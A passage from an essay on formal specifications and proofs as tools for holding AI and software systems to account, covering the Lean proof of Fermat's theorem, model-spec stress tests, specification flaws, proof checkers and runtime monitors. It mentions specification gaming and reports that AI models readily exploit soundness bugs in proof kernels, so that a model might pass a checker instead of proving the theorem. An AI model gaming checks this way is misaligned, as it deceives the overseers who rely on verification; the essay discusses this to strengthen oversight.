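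A small slip in this line could make the statement false or trivially true. Without "a > 0", the statement would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and no proof of it could exist. If the writer had added "n < 2" to the conditions, no number could meet them all, so the statement would be true only because it covered no cases, and it could be proved in a line or two. The kernel would accept that proof, because it checks only whether the proof establishes the statement as written.

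Anthropic therefore checked the statement separately from the proof. A tool called comparator confirmed that the theorem Claude had proved was exactly the one in a reference file that relied only on Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. The final build also derived Mathlib's own version of Fermat's theorem from Claude's. These comparisons meant that the definitions the agents had invented could not weaken the result. A second checker, written independently in a different language, also accepted the whole proof.

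The list of assumptions was equally short, because the proof rests on Lean's three standard axioms and the build fails if it uses any others. Reading that list is worthwhile because it can reveal a bogus proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) recounts how staff at a security company used a fault in one of Lean's text-handling functions to get a tiny bogus proof of Fermat's theorem marked as correct, but Lean's printed list of axioms included a fourth.

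The intermediate theorems are much harder to audit than the final one. In one case, an agent reviewed a lemma and passed it, but a second agent computed a case that the first had only reasoned about and found that the lemma was false. Such an error wastes time but cannot corrupt the result, because the kernel rejects any proof of a false lemma. The kernel cannot catch a wrong goal in this way, because a wrong goal may well be provable.

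The names of the intermediate theorems can also mislead. The agents proved results labelled "Ribet" and "Mazur" after famous theorems, but only in the special cases that the argument needed. Anthropic reports that the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. A component labelled "collision avoidance" could mislead engineers in the same way if it was verified only for dry roads.

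Even though the proof is public, a full check takes nearly six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory. When the project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 26 per cent of the proof files changed, although the theorem stayed the same. To repeat a check, an auditor needs to know the exact versions of both the specification and the checker.

This statement was so easy to trust because mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for centuries, other people had already written it in Lean, and it involves only whole numbers and powers. Few mission-critical systems have these advantages. The sentence "the cars never touch" is even shorter, but somebody has to write new definitions of position, time and the edge of a car for it. An auditor has to read those definitions as part of the statement.

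### Readable but undecided: behaviour documents

AI companies publish a different kind of specification, written in ordinary prose. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the values and judgement the company wants the model to have, and adds a few absolute prohibitions. Any patient adult can read these documents, which usually explain the reasons for their rules and carry dates. They are easier to read than RSS, and their rules are easier to trace to the needs behind them.

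Model specifications are much less useful for deciding whether a response complies. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated a large set of requests that force a model to favour one legitimate value over another. They tested twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases.

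The researchers then compared the answers of five OpenAI models with the Model Spec. All five broke the spec together 5 to 13 times as often where models disagreed most as they did elsewhere. The researchers also asked three leading models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to judge whether answers complied. The judges' agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the judges rule half the answers compliant, this means that any two of them disagree on about 29% of answers.

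That figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary use, because the researchers sought out hard cases and the judges were AI models rather than lawyers or trained auditors. But hard cases are the ones that reach a forum. If OpenAI and a regulator disagreed about one of these answers, both could quote the Model Spec in good faith.

Vague standards can still support accountability. Courts have applied "reasonable care" to drivers for generations, and past judgements gradually settle what it requires. A court's ruling also ends the dispute, even if another judge would have disagreed. Behaviour documents do not yet have an independent interpreter whose rulings bind the company. Creating one could do more to make compliance decidable than translating the documents into logic, particularly where a rule depends on judging a user's intent.

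### Public, exact and trivially satisfied

A specification can be readable, exact and public and still demand almost nothing. Suppose a government agency uses an AI system to decide benefit claims and publishes this rule:

∀x [ Flagged(x) → ReviewedWithin10Days(x) ]

Suppose a formal specification requires a person to review a refused claim within ten days if a caseworker has flagged the refusal as doubtful. In one year the system refuses 10,000 claims, caseworkers flag 12, and the agency reviews all 12 on time. The agency can truthfully report full compliance, although no one has reviewed the other 9,988 refusals. If caseworkers had flagged none, the agency would have complied without reviewing any.

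Logicians call a rule vacuously true when its "if" part never applies, and some verification tools detect this automatically. An auditor can also check by hand, by asking the agency to state how often the "if" part applied and to describe a plausible way of running the system that would break the rule. If the agency cannot describe one, the rule does not constrain how the system is run.

The formula lets the auditor see at a glance that everything depends on "Flagged", and so ask who does the flagging and under what instructions. But the auditor cannot tell from the logic that 12 is too few. Rejected claimants and their advisers are more likely to notice that, which is a practical reason to include the right to object among the conditions.

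### The objection that nobody reads a program's proof

The best-known attack on program verification concerns who reads the proof. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) begins with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Its discoverer explains the proof to colleagues, writes it up and sends it to referees. Readers then restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other proofs, and they grow more confident in it as it holds up. Errors can still go unnoticed, as in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture, which was accepted for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw.

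De Millo and colleagues argued that proofs about programs can never go through this process. Such proofs run to dozens of pages even for tiny programs, and they contain no ideas that would make anyone want to read them. Other people can't build on them either, because a proof about one program may not carry over to another that differs by a single line. People therefore have to accept these proofs on faith or reject them.

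In "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs", De Millo, Lipton and Perlis imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". He still does not know the limits within which the program works, or what happens beyond them. They also feared that trust in the verifier's result would make failures worse, because designers remove safeguards against errors they believe impossible. Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, already had no special provision for handling run-time errors, because, its designers wrote, verified programs should not have any.

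A proof checker can check the proof, so people can concentrate on reading the statement. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement but a proof that hardly anyone could audit line by line. Sceptics do not have to accept the result on faith, because they can run the checker themselves or write another one.

Human scrutiny is also less dependable than the objection requires. De Millo and colleagues describe an American group and a Japanese group that published contradictory results in topology, exchanged proofs and could not find a mistake in either. Opinion turned against the Japanese proof only after a third group sided with the Americans. If both groups had written their proofs for a sound checker, it would have rejected at least one.

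The critics considered fully automatic verification out of the question, partly because formal proofs would be too long, but the Fermat proof shows that 13 million lines is now manageable. Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) calls their view plausible for 1979 but argues that AI tools are quickly making it outdated.

De Millo and colleagues' objections to specifications have lasted better. They pointed out that requirements start out informal and programs are formal, so getting from one to the other must involve an informal step that no proof covers. Computational Complexity (2021), a blog on theoretical computer science, revisited the paper and added that mathematicians usually know what they want to prove, whereas it is difficult even to state carefully what should be proved about a program. Aktagon agrees that the translation loses information, and recommends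 specification languages that let writers try out unusual cases as they write.

Another objection is that checking a program against a specification is informative only if people derived the two independently. When a check fails, developers sometimes change the program and sometimes the specification. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that many changes to ordinary software also alter its formal specification, whereas in mathematics nobody can repair a broken proof by altering the theorem. A developer with a deadline could therefore get a program to pass a braking rule by raising the permitted delay from half a second to one second. Aktagon replies, correctly, that people decide whether to change the program or the specification. This is why specifications need dated versions and named owners, which let a forum find out who weakened the rule and when.

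Aktagon too quickly dismisses the worry about the "VERIFIED" stamp on the grounds that the worry assumes the worst of engineers. The Euclid designers were capable, and they left out a safeguard because they expected proofs to make it unnecessary. A list of assumptions partly remedies this because engineers can use it to see where the proof stops applying and where they still need a backup.

The hardest problem for the reply is length. The reply works for Fermat's theorem because the statement is one line, but De Millo and colleagues observed that the specification of a real system is often about as long as the system itself and may change daily. Their example was the French national railways' payroll, which used more than 3,000 pay rates, including separate rates for driving uphill and downhill. No auditor will read that many rates as carefully as mathematicians read Fermat's statement.

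However, the railway's employees can share the work of checking the specification. Each driver knows the few rates that apply to her and has a good reason to check them, so many people can check a long specification even though few will ever check its proof. A driver can notice that her uphill rate is wrong without understanding the proof, but she has to be able to see the table, and the railway has to be obliged to answer her complaint.

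## Whether the specification says what was meant

A railway driver who finds a wrong uphill rate in the payroll table does so by comparing the table with what she and her employer agreed. According to premise 3, people can check specifications in general this way and, before anyone is hurt, repair a clause that departs from what its writers intended. A proof cannot make this comparison, because what the writers intended exists only in people's heads.

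### Wishes, blueprint and behaviour

In 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, of the AI company DeepMind, distinguished three specifications. The ideal specification is what the designers want, the design specification is what they use to build the system, and the revealed specification is how the system behaves. For a neural network, the design specification is the objective function, the quantity that training tries to raise or lower. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes similar levels. The designers of a language model may want sensible answers to any prompt, but they train it to predict the next word of a text, which is a powerful but imperfect substitute.

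Validation checks whether the specification matches what its designers wanted, and verification checks whether the system's behaviour matches the specification. Neither kind of mismatch is unique to AI, and Alexander (2018) pointed out in *AI and safety* that the problem is not restricted to machine learning "or even to software". But a system that optimises hard for a high score may exploit whatever its designers left out of the specification. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome.

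A system can have both a training objective and a formal specification. For example, a manufacturer might train a car's network to imitate good drivers and then verify only that the car keeps the RSS distance. The specification is a check on the trained behaviour, but because people write it too, it can fail to capture what they meant, just as a training objective can.

### A sorting routine

Suppose a programmer needs a routine that takes a list of numbers, a, and returns a list, b, with the same numbers in ascending order. She writes that each item must be no larger than the next:

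∀i [ 1 ≤ i < length(b) → b_i ≤ b_(i+1) ]

A routine that returns an empty list for every input satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no neighbouring elements to compare. So does a routine that always returns [1, 2, 3]. The specification is too weak because it does not connect the output to the input.

The obvious repairs are too weak as well. If she adds that b must be as long as a, the routine can turn [3, 1, 3] into [0, 0, 0]. If she also requires the two lists to contain the same values, it can return [1, 1, 3], which is ordered, has three items and contains only 1s and 3s. The second clause has to count:

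∀x [ count(x, b) = count(x, a) ]

The second clause requires the output b to contain each value exactly as often as the input a does. Together, the two clauses allow only one output for each list of numbers. But if the routine sorts staff records by surname, two people called Martin may come out in either order. If a payroll clerk expects the longer-serving Martin first, the specification needs a third clause.

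A specification can also be too strong. If the programmer types < instead of ≤ in the first clause, no output satisfies the specification for the input [3, 1, 3], because two 3s cannot be in strictly increasing order.

The usual form of a correctness claim leaves further gaps. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) states it roughly as follows: if the input meets condition φ and the program finishes, the result meets condition ψ. A sorting routine that never finishes satisfies this claim, so its author has to prove separately that it finishes. The specification writer can also make φ too narrow. If φ admits only one-item lists, a routine that returns its input unchanged satisfies the claim.

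Specifications for real software can have the same weaknesses. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) presents specifications for repairs to existing programs. One repair is to a plotting library that was cutting off parts of some histograms, and the repaired code must compute a box around the data. One clause requires every point to lie inside the box, but an enormous box would satisfy that, so four more clauses require each side to touch a point.

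### A requirement without a formula

*Abductive Vibe Coding* (Murphy, Babikian and Chechik, 2026) gives an example of a requirement that people might interpret differently, unlike the requirement that a list be sorted. A developer, Alice, asks an AI model to write a program that scores a financial firm's client accounts for signs of money laundering. The program must flag each account, clear it or refer it to a person, and give its reasons. Alice requires those reasons to be "non-speculative and non-accusatory".

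The method that Murphy and colleagues are developing has the AI write this requirement in logic without defining its two difficult words:

∀x ∀s [ s ∈ reasons(x) → ( ¬Accusatory(s) ∧ ¬Speculative(s) ) ]

The requirement is that the program never gives an accusatory or speculative reason for any account. Nobody can check that directly, so the AI splits it into two claims. The first is that every reason the program can give is one of seven fixed sentences in its code, which an analysis tool can confirm by examining the code. The second is that none of those sentences is accusatory or speculative, which Alice has to judge herself. If she is satisfied and the tool confirms the first claim, the requirement holds for every account the program will ever process.

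Alice may still hesitate over one of the sentences, "Documented contextual factors may explain some observed activity", because a strict reader could call "may explain" speculation. The logic can't settle that, but it means she only has to worry about a few sentences instead of every future explanation, and she could take those sentences to the firm's lawyers.

This works only because the program chooses from a fixed list. If a language model composed a new explanation for each client, there would be no list to read. Murphy and colleagues present work in progress with one worked example, and they do not report testing how carefully engineers read such checklists. They note that a reviewer may have an incentive to accept an explanation, since rejecting it could mean more work.

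### Methods of validation

People who cannot read a formula can usually judge an example of what it allows. A tool can search for an input and an output that satisfy the formula but would surprise its writer, such as the input [3, 1, 2] with an empty list as output. The writer rejects the example, adds a clause, and runs the search again. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann suggests that narrow AI systems could run this search and pick the examples they predict will most surprise people.

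The search should also look for a case that meets the specification's conditions, because if none exists, the rule is vacuously true. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) repeats an example from a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues, who gave an AI translator the deliberately false step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51, when the correct value is 45. The translator turned the step into a theorem in which x had to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false claim became provable.

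A more aggressive method is to write a wrong program and try to get the verifier to accept it. Ma and colleagues did this in stages for each of their software repairs:

1. They checked that the old, faulty code failed the new specification.
2. They changed the correct code one operator at a time, and required most of the altered versions to fail.
3. AI auditors tried to write incorrect programs that passed, to show that the specification was too weak.
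4. Auditors also looked for correct behaviour that the specification rejected, to show that it was too strong.

In the sorting example, the routine that returns an empty list would expose the missing clause at stage 3, and a list with two 3s would expose the mistyped < at stage 4. However, the auditors need to know which programs are wrong. Ma and colleagues could use the developers' fix as a guide, but the designers of a new system have no finished version to consult.

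Domain experts can supply some of that knowledge, but a specialist in money laundering is unlikely to notice a misplaced logical symbol. Evidence of how often such slips occur comes from an audit of CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming problems, each with a specification that people wrote for the theorem prover Lean. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to check the specifications and concluded that 80 were faulty. CLEVER's authors reviewed each finding and accepted them all.

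Of the 80, 48 had mistakes in how they expressed the problem in Lean. The most common was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". In the braking rule, this would turn "if a person is close ahead, the car brakes" into "a person is close ahead and the car brakes", which no car can satisfy on an empty road. Another 21 were based on a misreading of the English description. A logician is better placed to catch mistakes in the Lean, and a domain expert is better placed to catch misreadings, so a review needs both. The domain expert will do better with examples than with formulas.

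The remaining method is to have two people, or two AI systems, formalise the same English text independently. A theorem prover then tries to show that any program satisfying one version also satisfies the other. If it finds a difference, either someone has made a mistake or the English has more than one reasonable meaning. In 13 of the CLEVER problems, the reference was sound but none of the AI's specifications matched it, because the AI had read the description differently. These differences most often concerned edge cases, which short descriptions tend to leave out.

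Agreement between two versions of a specification is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both may contain the same error. Specifications count as equivalent when the same programs satisfy them, so two that no program can satisfy are also equivalent. Sosso and colleagues found that Claude had proved two equivalences of this kind.

Verification is a poor substitute for these methods. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the CLEVER specifications that the audit had found faulty.

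### How well AI systems write specifications

AI systems now write many specifications as well as the proofs. *Pre-QED* (2026) argues that the bottleneck in verification by AI agents has moved from how to prove a claim to which claim to prove. Measurements from three 2026 studies, by Sosso, by Ma, and by Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, give very different impressions of how serious this bottleneck is. The third study, *VeriBench*, asked AI coding agents to turn Python programs into Lean, with theorems about what the programs do.

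| Study | What the AI received | What counted as success | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sosso and colleagues | A description of one small function | A reasonable reading of the description | 98.8% of 161 problems | The AI system itself, with inspection by the researchers |
| Ma and colleagues | A report of a real software fault, and the code | Passing an audit for five properties | 46% to 61% of 500 faults, depending on the verifier | A majority of three AI auditors |
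| Miranda and colleagues | A Python program | The same meaning as theorems that human curators had approved | An average rating of at most 0.156 out of 1 | An AI model, rating each answer three times |

The definition of success explains much of the difference. In the study by Sosso and colleagues, first released as *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Claude wrote specifications that counted as valid for 159 problems but proved equivalence to CLEVER's own specification for only 67. Faults in CLEVER's specifications account for most of that gap. On the 80 problems where CLEVER's specification was sound, Claude wrote a valid specification for 78 and proved equivalence for 65. The 98.8 per cent figure also uses Claude's best result over up to three runs. The first run, with the simplest instructions, gave 91.3 per cent.

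VeriBench is harsher because the agent has to guess which facts about a program the curators considered important. It can state a true and useful theorem and still get a low rating because the reference contains a different one. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average rating for similarity of meaning, 0.156, but it worked on a somewhat different set of tasks, and Lean accepted only 21 per cent of its files as well formed. Lean accepted every file from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, yet their average ratings were 0.102 and 0.098. Because these are averages of similarity, 0.10 does not mean that one theorem in ten matched. The contrast shows that passing type checking is little evidence of a good specification, since Lean accepts any well-formed statement, including a useless one.

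Ma and colleagues studied faults that are closer to those found in maintaining a mission-critical system, because the software is large and the reports are vague. Their auditors checked that a specification covered all legitimate inputs, accepted correct programs, rejected incorrect ones, made only true assumptions about the surrounding code, and covered all the requested behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 did well on most of these checks but failed the last on 37 to 52 per cent of faults. It typically described a few functions correctly and left out others that the repair also needed, so an auditor reading such a specification will find nothing wrong with any clause in it.

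Ma and colleagues also measured the effect of a correct specification. Without one, Claude repaired 85.0 per cent of the faults, judged by tests it had not seen. The rate barely changed when Claude wrote its own specification and verified its work against that. With a correct specification, the rate rose to about 95 per cent, partly because the specification showed which functions to change.

The tests were too lenient. Claude's patches passed them on 85.0 per cent of faults, but on only 58.2 per cent did the patches also pass an audit in which AI auditors looked for inputs where they behaved differently from the developers' fix. Nearly a third of the patches that passed the tests were therefore wrong on some input. When Claude was given the specification in structured English, its patches passed the tests on 97.8 per cent of faults but still passed the audit on only 80.0 per cent. With formal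 specifications and a verifier, the audit pass rate was less than one percentage point below the test pass rate.

All three studies depend on AI judges. VeriBench's judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also the model inside two of the five systems it rated. Miranda and colleagues compared a different AI judge with five human raters and found a correlation of 0.61, or about 0.38 when they compared rankings. Their earlier abstract reported 0.70, but they later explained that the files needed to reproduce that figure are missing.

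The auditors in SWE-PROOF can run a suspect program through the verifier, so anyone can reproduce the evidence for some of their objections. Their approvals mean only that they found no fault. In the CLEVER study, people outside the research team confirmed the faults in the references, but nobody outside it confirmed that Claude's own specifications were valid. AI judges overlook mistakes, and Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of specifications for another verifier, Verus, in which they missed a quarter of the failures. The 98.8 per cent is therefore probably too high, and it applies only to small, well-described functions. For larger systems, I expect the main danger to be omissions of the kind Ma and colleagues found.

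### Safety in an open world

The methods above are meant to find mistakes in the specification of a definite task. A more basic objection is that safety is not a definite task. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whom Ammann quotes, wrote that "Safety in an open world cannot be proved" because a proof would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty. Nobody can list in advance every way a system might cause harm, and a proof does not cover the harms missing from the list.

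Ammann replies that engineers can name particular states that the system must not enter in a particular setting, without having to define safety as a whole. They specify separately what the system should achieve. The verifier then checks that the system reaches its goal and avoids the forbidden states. For an electricity grid, one forbidden state might be any line carrying more current than its rating. The specification has to include the goal because a controller could prevent every overload by disconnecting all customers.

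The task is easier if the specification forbids more than is strictly necessary. Ammann gives the example of a virus. Predicting exactly how it would affect a person is hopeless, but scientists could check whether any of its proteins would let it enter a human cell, and a rule could forbid making any virus that can enter one. This rule would also prohibit some useful gene therapies, and it would permit a virus that destroys crops because it covers only human infection.

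The reply works well for grids and other settings where engineers can measure the dangerous states and largely agree on them. It does not defeat Dietterich's objection, because it replaces a proof of safety with a proof that certain listed harms will not occur. The smaller claim is still useful for accountability. If the list omits something, as in accidents where nobody had written down the requirement that mattered, a forum can ask who drew up the list and whether they should have known better.

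The reply fails for chatbots, as Ammann concedes, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety in it formally. Suppose a nurse checking a chart and a person thinking of suicide both ask a chatbot how much paracetamol is dangerous. The same answer would help the nurse but might lead to the other person's death, so no rule about the text alone can separate safe answers from unsafe ones. The danger depends on the reader's circumstances, which the system cannot observe and nobody knows how to model.

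A developer can still specify some of what a chatbot does. The developer could prove that the software around the chatbot never sends a payment without the customer's confirmation, or lets one customer's conversation read another's records. These guarantees are useful, but a company that advertised such a chatbot as "verified safe" would mislead its customers, who mainly worry about what it might tell them.

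### Who settles a contested value

People still disagree about values even where the setting is bounded and the formula is clear. Alice's program gives an account 6 points for a transaction involving a high-risk country, 3 if the account is less than 90 days old, and further points for other signs. It flags an account at 8 points or more and refers it to a person at 4 or more. A woman who has just moved to the country, opened an account and sent money to her parents in a high-risk country scores 9, so the program flags her account. The program can subtract up to 4 points for mitigating circumstances. Subtracting all 4 would lower her score to 5, and a person would review her account instead.

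A tool can prove that the program uses these weights and that a higher score never leads to a milder decision, but not that a new account should count half as much as a high-risk country. In Murphy and colleagues' example, the AI model proposes the weights, and Alice also has to check whether they are appropriate. Her employer has reason to fear fines if it misses a money launderer, while the woman would be harmed by a wrongful flag and has no say in the weights.

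A vague phrase would have hidden this conflict. Legislators often agree on a word such as "reasonable" because each side hopes the courts will later read it in its favour. But a formula needs a specific number before the system runs, and if the law doesn't give one, whoever writes the code has to choose it.

Ammann argues that specifications are open to democratic input, and that society's tolerance for risk should ideally come from "collective deliberation". She offers no procedure for settling disagreements that remain after deliberation. A regulator could set the weights for every bank, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to do for driverless cars. That would give the woman a public body to complain to, and stop banks from competing by being careless. But unless the regulator had a duty to consult recent migrants, it would hear from them far less often than from banks.

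Publishing the weights could also help launderers avoid detection. The program adds 3 points when an account has two or more transactions of at least 100,000, and a launderer who knew this would keep each transfer just below that amount. One compromise is to disclose such thresholds only to an independent auditor and publish the weights for things that honest customers can't easily change, such as where their family lives. The woman could then object to the 6 and the 3, and the bank or its regulator would have to defend them.

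## Showing that the running system meets its specification

Suppose the bank publishes the rule that a new account adds 3 points to a customer's score. The woman whose account Alice's program flagged still can't tell whether the bank's computers add 3 or 5. Premise 4 is that outsiders can check this without trusting the bank. To do so, they need a proof that a particular program follows the published rule and evidence that the bank is running that program.

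### How a proof certificate works

The tiny braking network described earlier brakes whenever 0.8·v − 0.3·d + 2 > 0, where v is the car's speed and d the gap ahead. Suppose a city requires any car travelling at 30 metres per second or more to brake when the gap is 80 metres or less. Testers could try thousands of speeds and gaps without covering them all. A proof covers them in three lines:

- v ≥ 30, so 0.8·v ≥ 24
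- d ≤ 80, so −0.3·d ≥ −24
- adding these two lines and the 2 gives 0.8·v − 0.3·d + 2 ≥ 2, which is more than 0

The certificate is the pair of multipliers, 0.8 and 0.3. A program called a prover searches for them, which can take days when there are thousands of inequalities. The checker only multiplies each assumption by its multiplier, adds up the results and compares the total with zero. It rejects the certificate if the multipliers are wrong, whether they came from a software fault, deliberate deception or an AI model's guess. A regulator can therefore accept a certificate from a company it distrusts.

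Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq divide the work in the same way for proofs of any kind. A person or an AI model writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from a fixed set of logical rules.

### The trusted base and its failures

The regulator still has to trust that the checker does its arithmetic correctly, that the formula it checks is the one in the car, and that the car's chip computes the formula accurately enough that rounding never turns a positive total negative. Together with the specification, these make up the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to show what it is supposed to show.

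Readers have to take more on trust when a proof is about real software. For Lean proofs about SP1, a system built around the open processor design RISC-V, the Ethereum Foundation lists the official model of RISC-V's instructions, the tools that translate that model and SP1's code into Lean, and the theorem statements with their axioms. Readers must also trust that no later processing of the code changes its meaning.

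In July 2026, Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, turned out to be faulty. A repository that appeared on 25 July contained a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Openwall (2026), a computer security project, reports that both the kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it. The release notes of 28 July from Lean (2026) confirm the kernel's fault. It mishandled one class of definitions, so a malicious program could get a proof of any theorem accepted, including a contradiction. Nanoda did not have this fault, but the bogus proof also exploited a separate bug in nanoda.

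Two of the precautions that protected the Fermat proof would not have caught this fault. Openwall proved 0 = 1 without adding an axiom, so an auditor who read the list of axioms would have seen nothing wrong. According to Lean's notes, the fault also let false proofs past comparator, the tool Anthropic used to confirm what its agents had proved.

More faults followed. The notes of 21 August from Lean (2026) describe one that let a bogus proof past both Lean's kernel and nanoda. Another fault corrupted memory on machines with at least 18 gigabytes free, and old versions of an arithmetic library could give wrong answers in rare cases. OpenAI's internal models found another fault, and an OpenAI agent wrote two exploits for it, both of which nanoda caught.

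Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, expects this to continue because, as Openwall quotes him, "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." This matters for accountability because AI models now write most of the long proofs, and a model that must produce a certificate may find it easier to exploit a bug in the checker than to prove the theorem. A forum should run each certificate through several checkers that share as little code as possible. It should also keep the certificate so that anyone can check it again after a faulty checker is repaired. Certificates for valid proofs should still pass, because a bug in the kernel doesn't make a valid proof invalid.

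Faults also occur in the software that a verified program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on the blog kirancodes.me, describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified. The agents had proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. The blogger removed the proofs and comments and had a Claude agent look for bugs. In over 105 million test runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code.

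But the agent did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code beneath every Lean program. A 156-byte file can list its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes long. When the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and tries to read an enormous amount of data into them. The agent also crashed lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified.

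Pedro Fonseca and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2017, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems in which several computers cooperate to store data or agree on a result. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the shim, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. Three were in the specifications, two were in the verification tools, and none were in the verified protocols. In one case the shim could pass on a duplicated network message, which the proof had assumed could not happen.

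Fonseca and colleagues then built a testing tool for these boundaries, and it could detect 13 of the 16. This supports combining proofs with tests of what the proofs assume. Tests may also catch a wrong specification. For example, Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the makers of the verified cryptographic library libcrux, reports that the library's specification for one calculation used the wrong rounding constant.

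### Proofs, probabilities and monitors

Engineers can offer a forum three different kinds of guarantee, and a crash means something different under each.

| Guarantee | What it establishes | What a single crash shows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no proof | No violation can occur while the assumptions hold | An assumption was false or part of the trusted base failed |
| Proven bound on a probability | Violations are at most this likely, given the probabilities in the model | Very little |
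| Runtime monitor | Every action the monitor passes obeys the rule, judged by the readings it receives | The log shows whether the monitor passed the action, blocked it too late or never received it |

A bound depends on the probabilities people put into it. Suppose a car has two sensing systems that each miss a pedestrian at most once in 1,000 encounters. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person at most once in a million encounters. Without independence, the best bound is one in 1,000, because the same fog may blind both. Someone should have to defend the assumption of independence, since it lowers the bound by a factor of 1,000.

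A forum can test such a bound only over many cases. If a maker has proved a bound of one crash per million journeys and its cars make two million, two crashes are consistent with the bound. Ten or more would have a probability of about 1 in 20,000 if the bound were true and the journeys independent, so a regulator could reasonably conclude that it was false. An injured passenger who sues over one crash gets little help from the bound.

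A monitor like the one in Ammann's backup design needs only a short proof. Suppose a program takes the speed command that the network proposes and replaces it with braking if the measured gap is below 102.75 metres. The proof shows that this program never passes on a command to accelerate when the measured gap is below that figure. It covers only the replacement step, so it works for a network of any size. The trusted base now includes the assumption that no command reaches the engine by another route. The method also needs an action that is safe at every moment, which is harder to find for an aircraft than for a car.

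### Proving that 123 libraries do not crash

The largest body of evidence about ordinary software comes from Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes software, feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

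Each fuzz test has an entry point, the place where it passes an input to the library. Claude turned existing tests into specifications and wrote proofs for 239 entry points, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report on the study. In outline, each specification has this form:

∀x [ Allowed(x) → ¬Crash(p, x) ]

Here p is the compiled program and x is an input. The proof covers every allowed value of x, whereas a fuzzer tries only some of them. The proofs are about the processor instructions themselves, so no one has to trust the compiler that produced those instructions. Rocq then checked the proofs independently of Claude.

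The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines per entry point, so an auditor would read the 239 specifications instead, as with the Fermat proof.

РБК-Украина reports hundreds of hidden bugs and describes five. In the first, a counter fell below zero and could make a decompression program write outside its memory. The second, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of working memory. An input of that size contains over 500 million bits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The third made a program read outside its memory after a particular sequence of file operations. The fourth was a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular XML parser, and the fifth was a logical error that let users bypass a restriction on loading files.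 Claude also fixed bugs and proved the corrected programs correct.

Anthropic stresses that a verified library may still contain bugs, because each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in its own proof. The work covers only single-threaded RISC-V programs running in a modelled Linux environment. These programs must also be statically linked, meaning that each file contains all the library code it uses.

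Most servers and phones use other processors. Compiling the same library for a laptop produces different instructions, which the proof does not cover, although repairs to the source code still help. The property is also modest, since an image decoder that turned every picture upside down could satisfy it. Still, "never crashes" requires no agreement about values and little knowledge of the application, so the result shows that cost is no longer the main obstacle where a simple and useful specification exists.

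### Aircraft networks and the limits of size

Proofs about learned components began with much smaller networks, such as those built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version of the system stored its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes, which was too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, and together they took up less than 3 megabytes.

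Each network receives five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: do nothing, turn left weakly or strongly, or turn right weakly or strongly. The system selects one of 45 networks based on its previous advice and the time left before the two aircraft reach the same height.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of these networks. Each network has 300 internal units, and each unit computes max(0, x). A unit therefore has two modes, outputting zero if x is negative and x otherwise. Once every unit's mode is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and a verifier can check the property with multipliers, as in the braking example. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to, which often lets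 it rule out enormous numbers of combinations at once.

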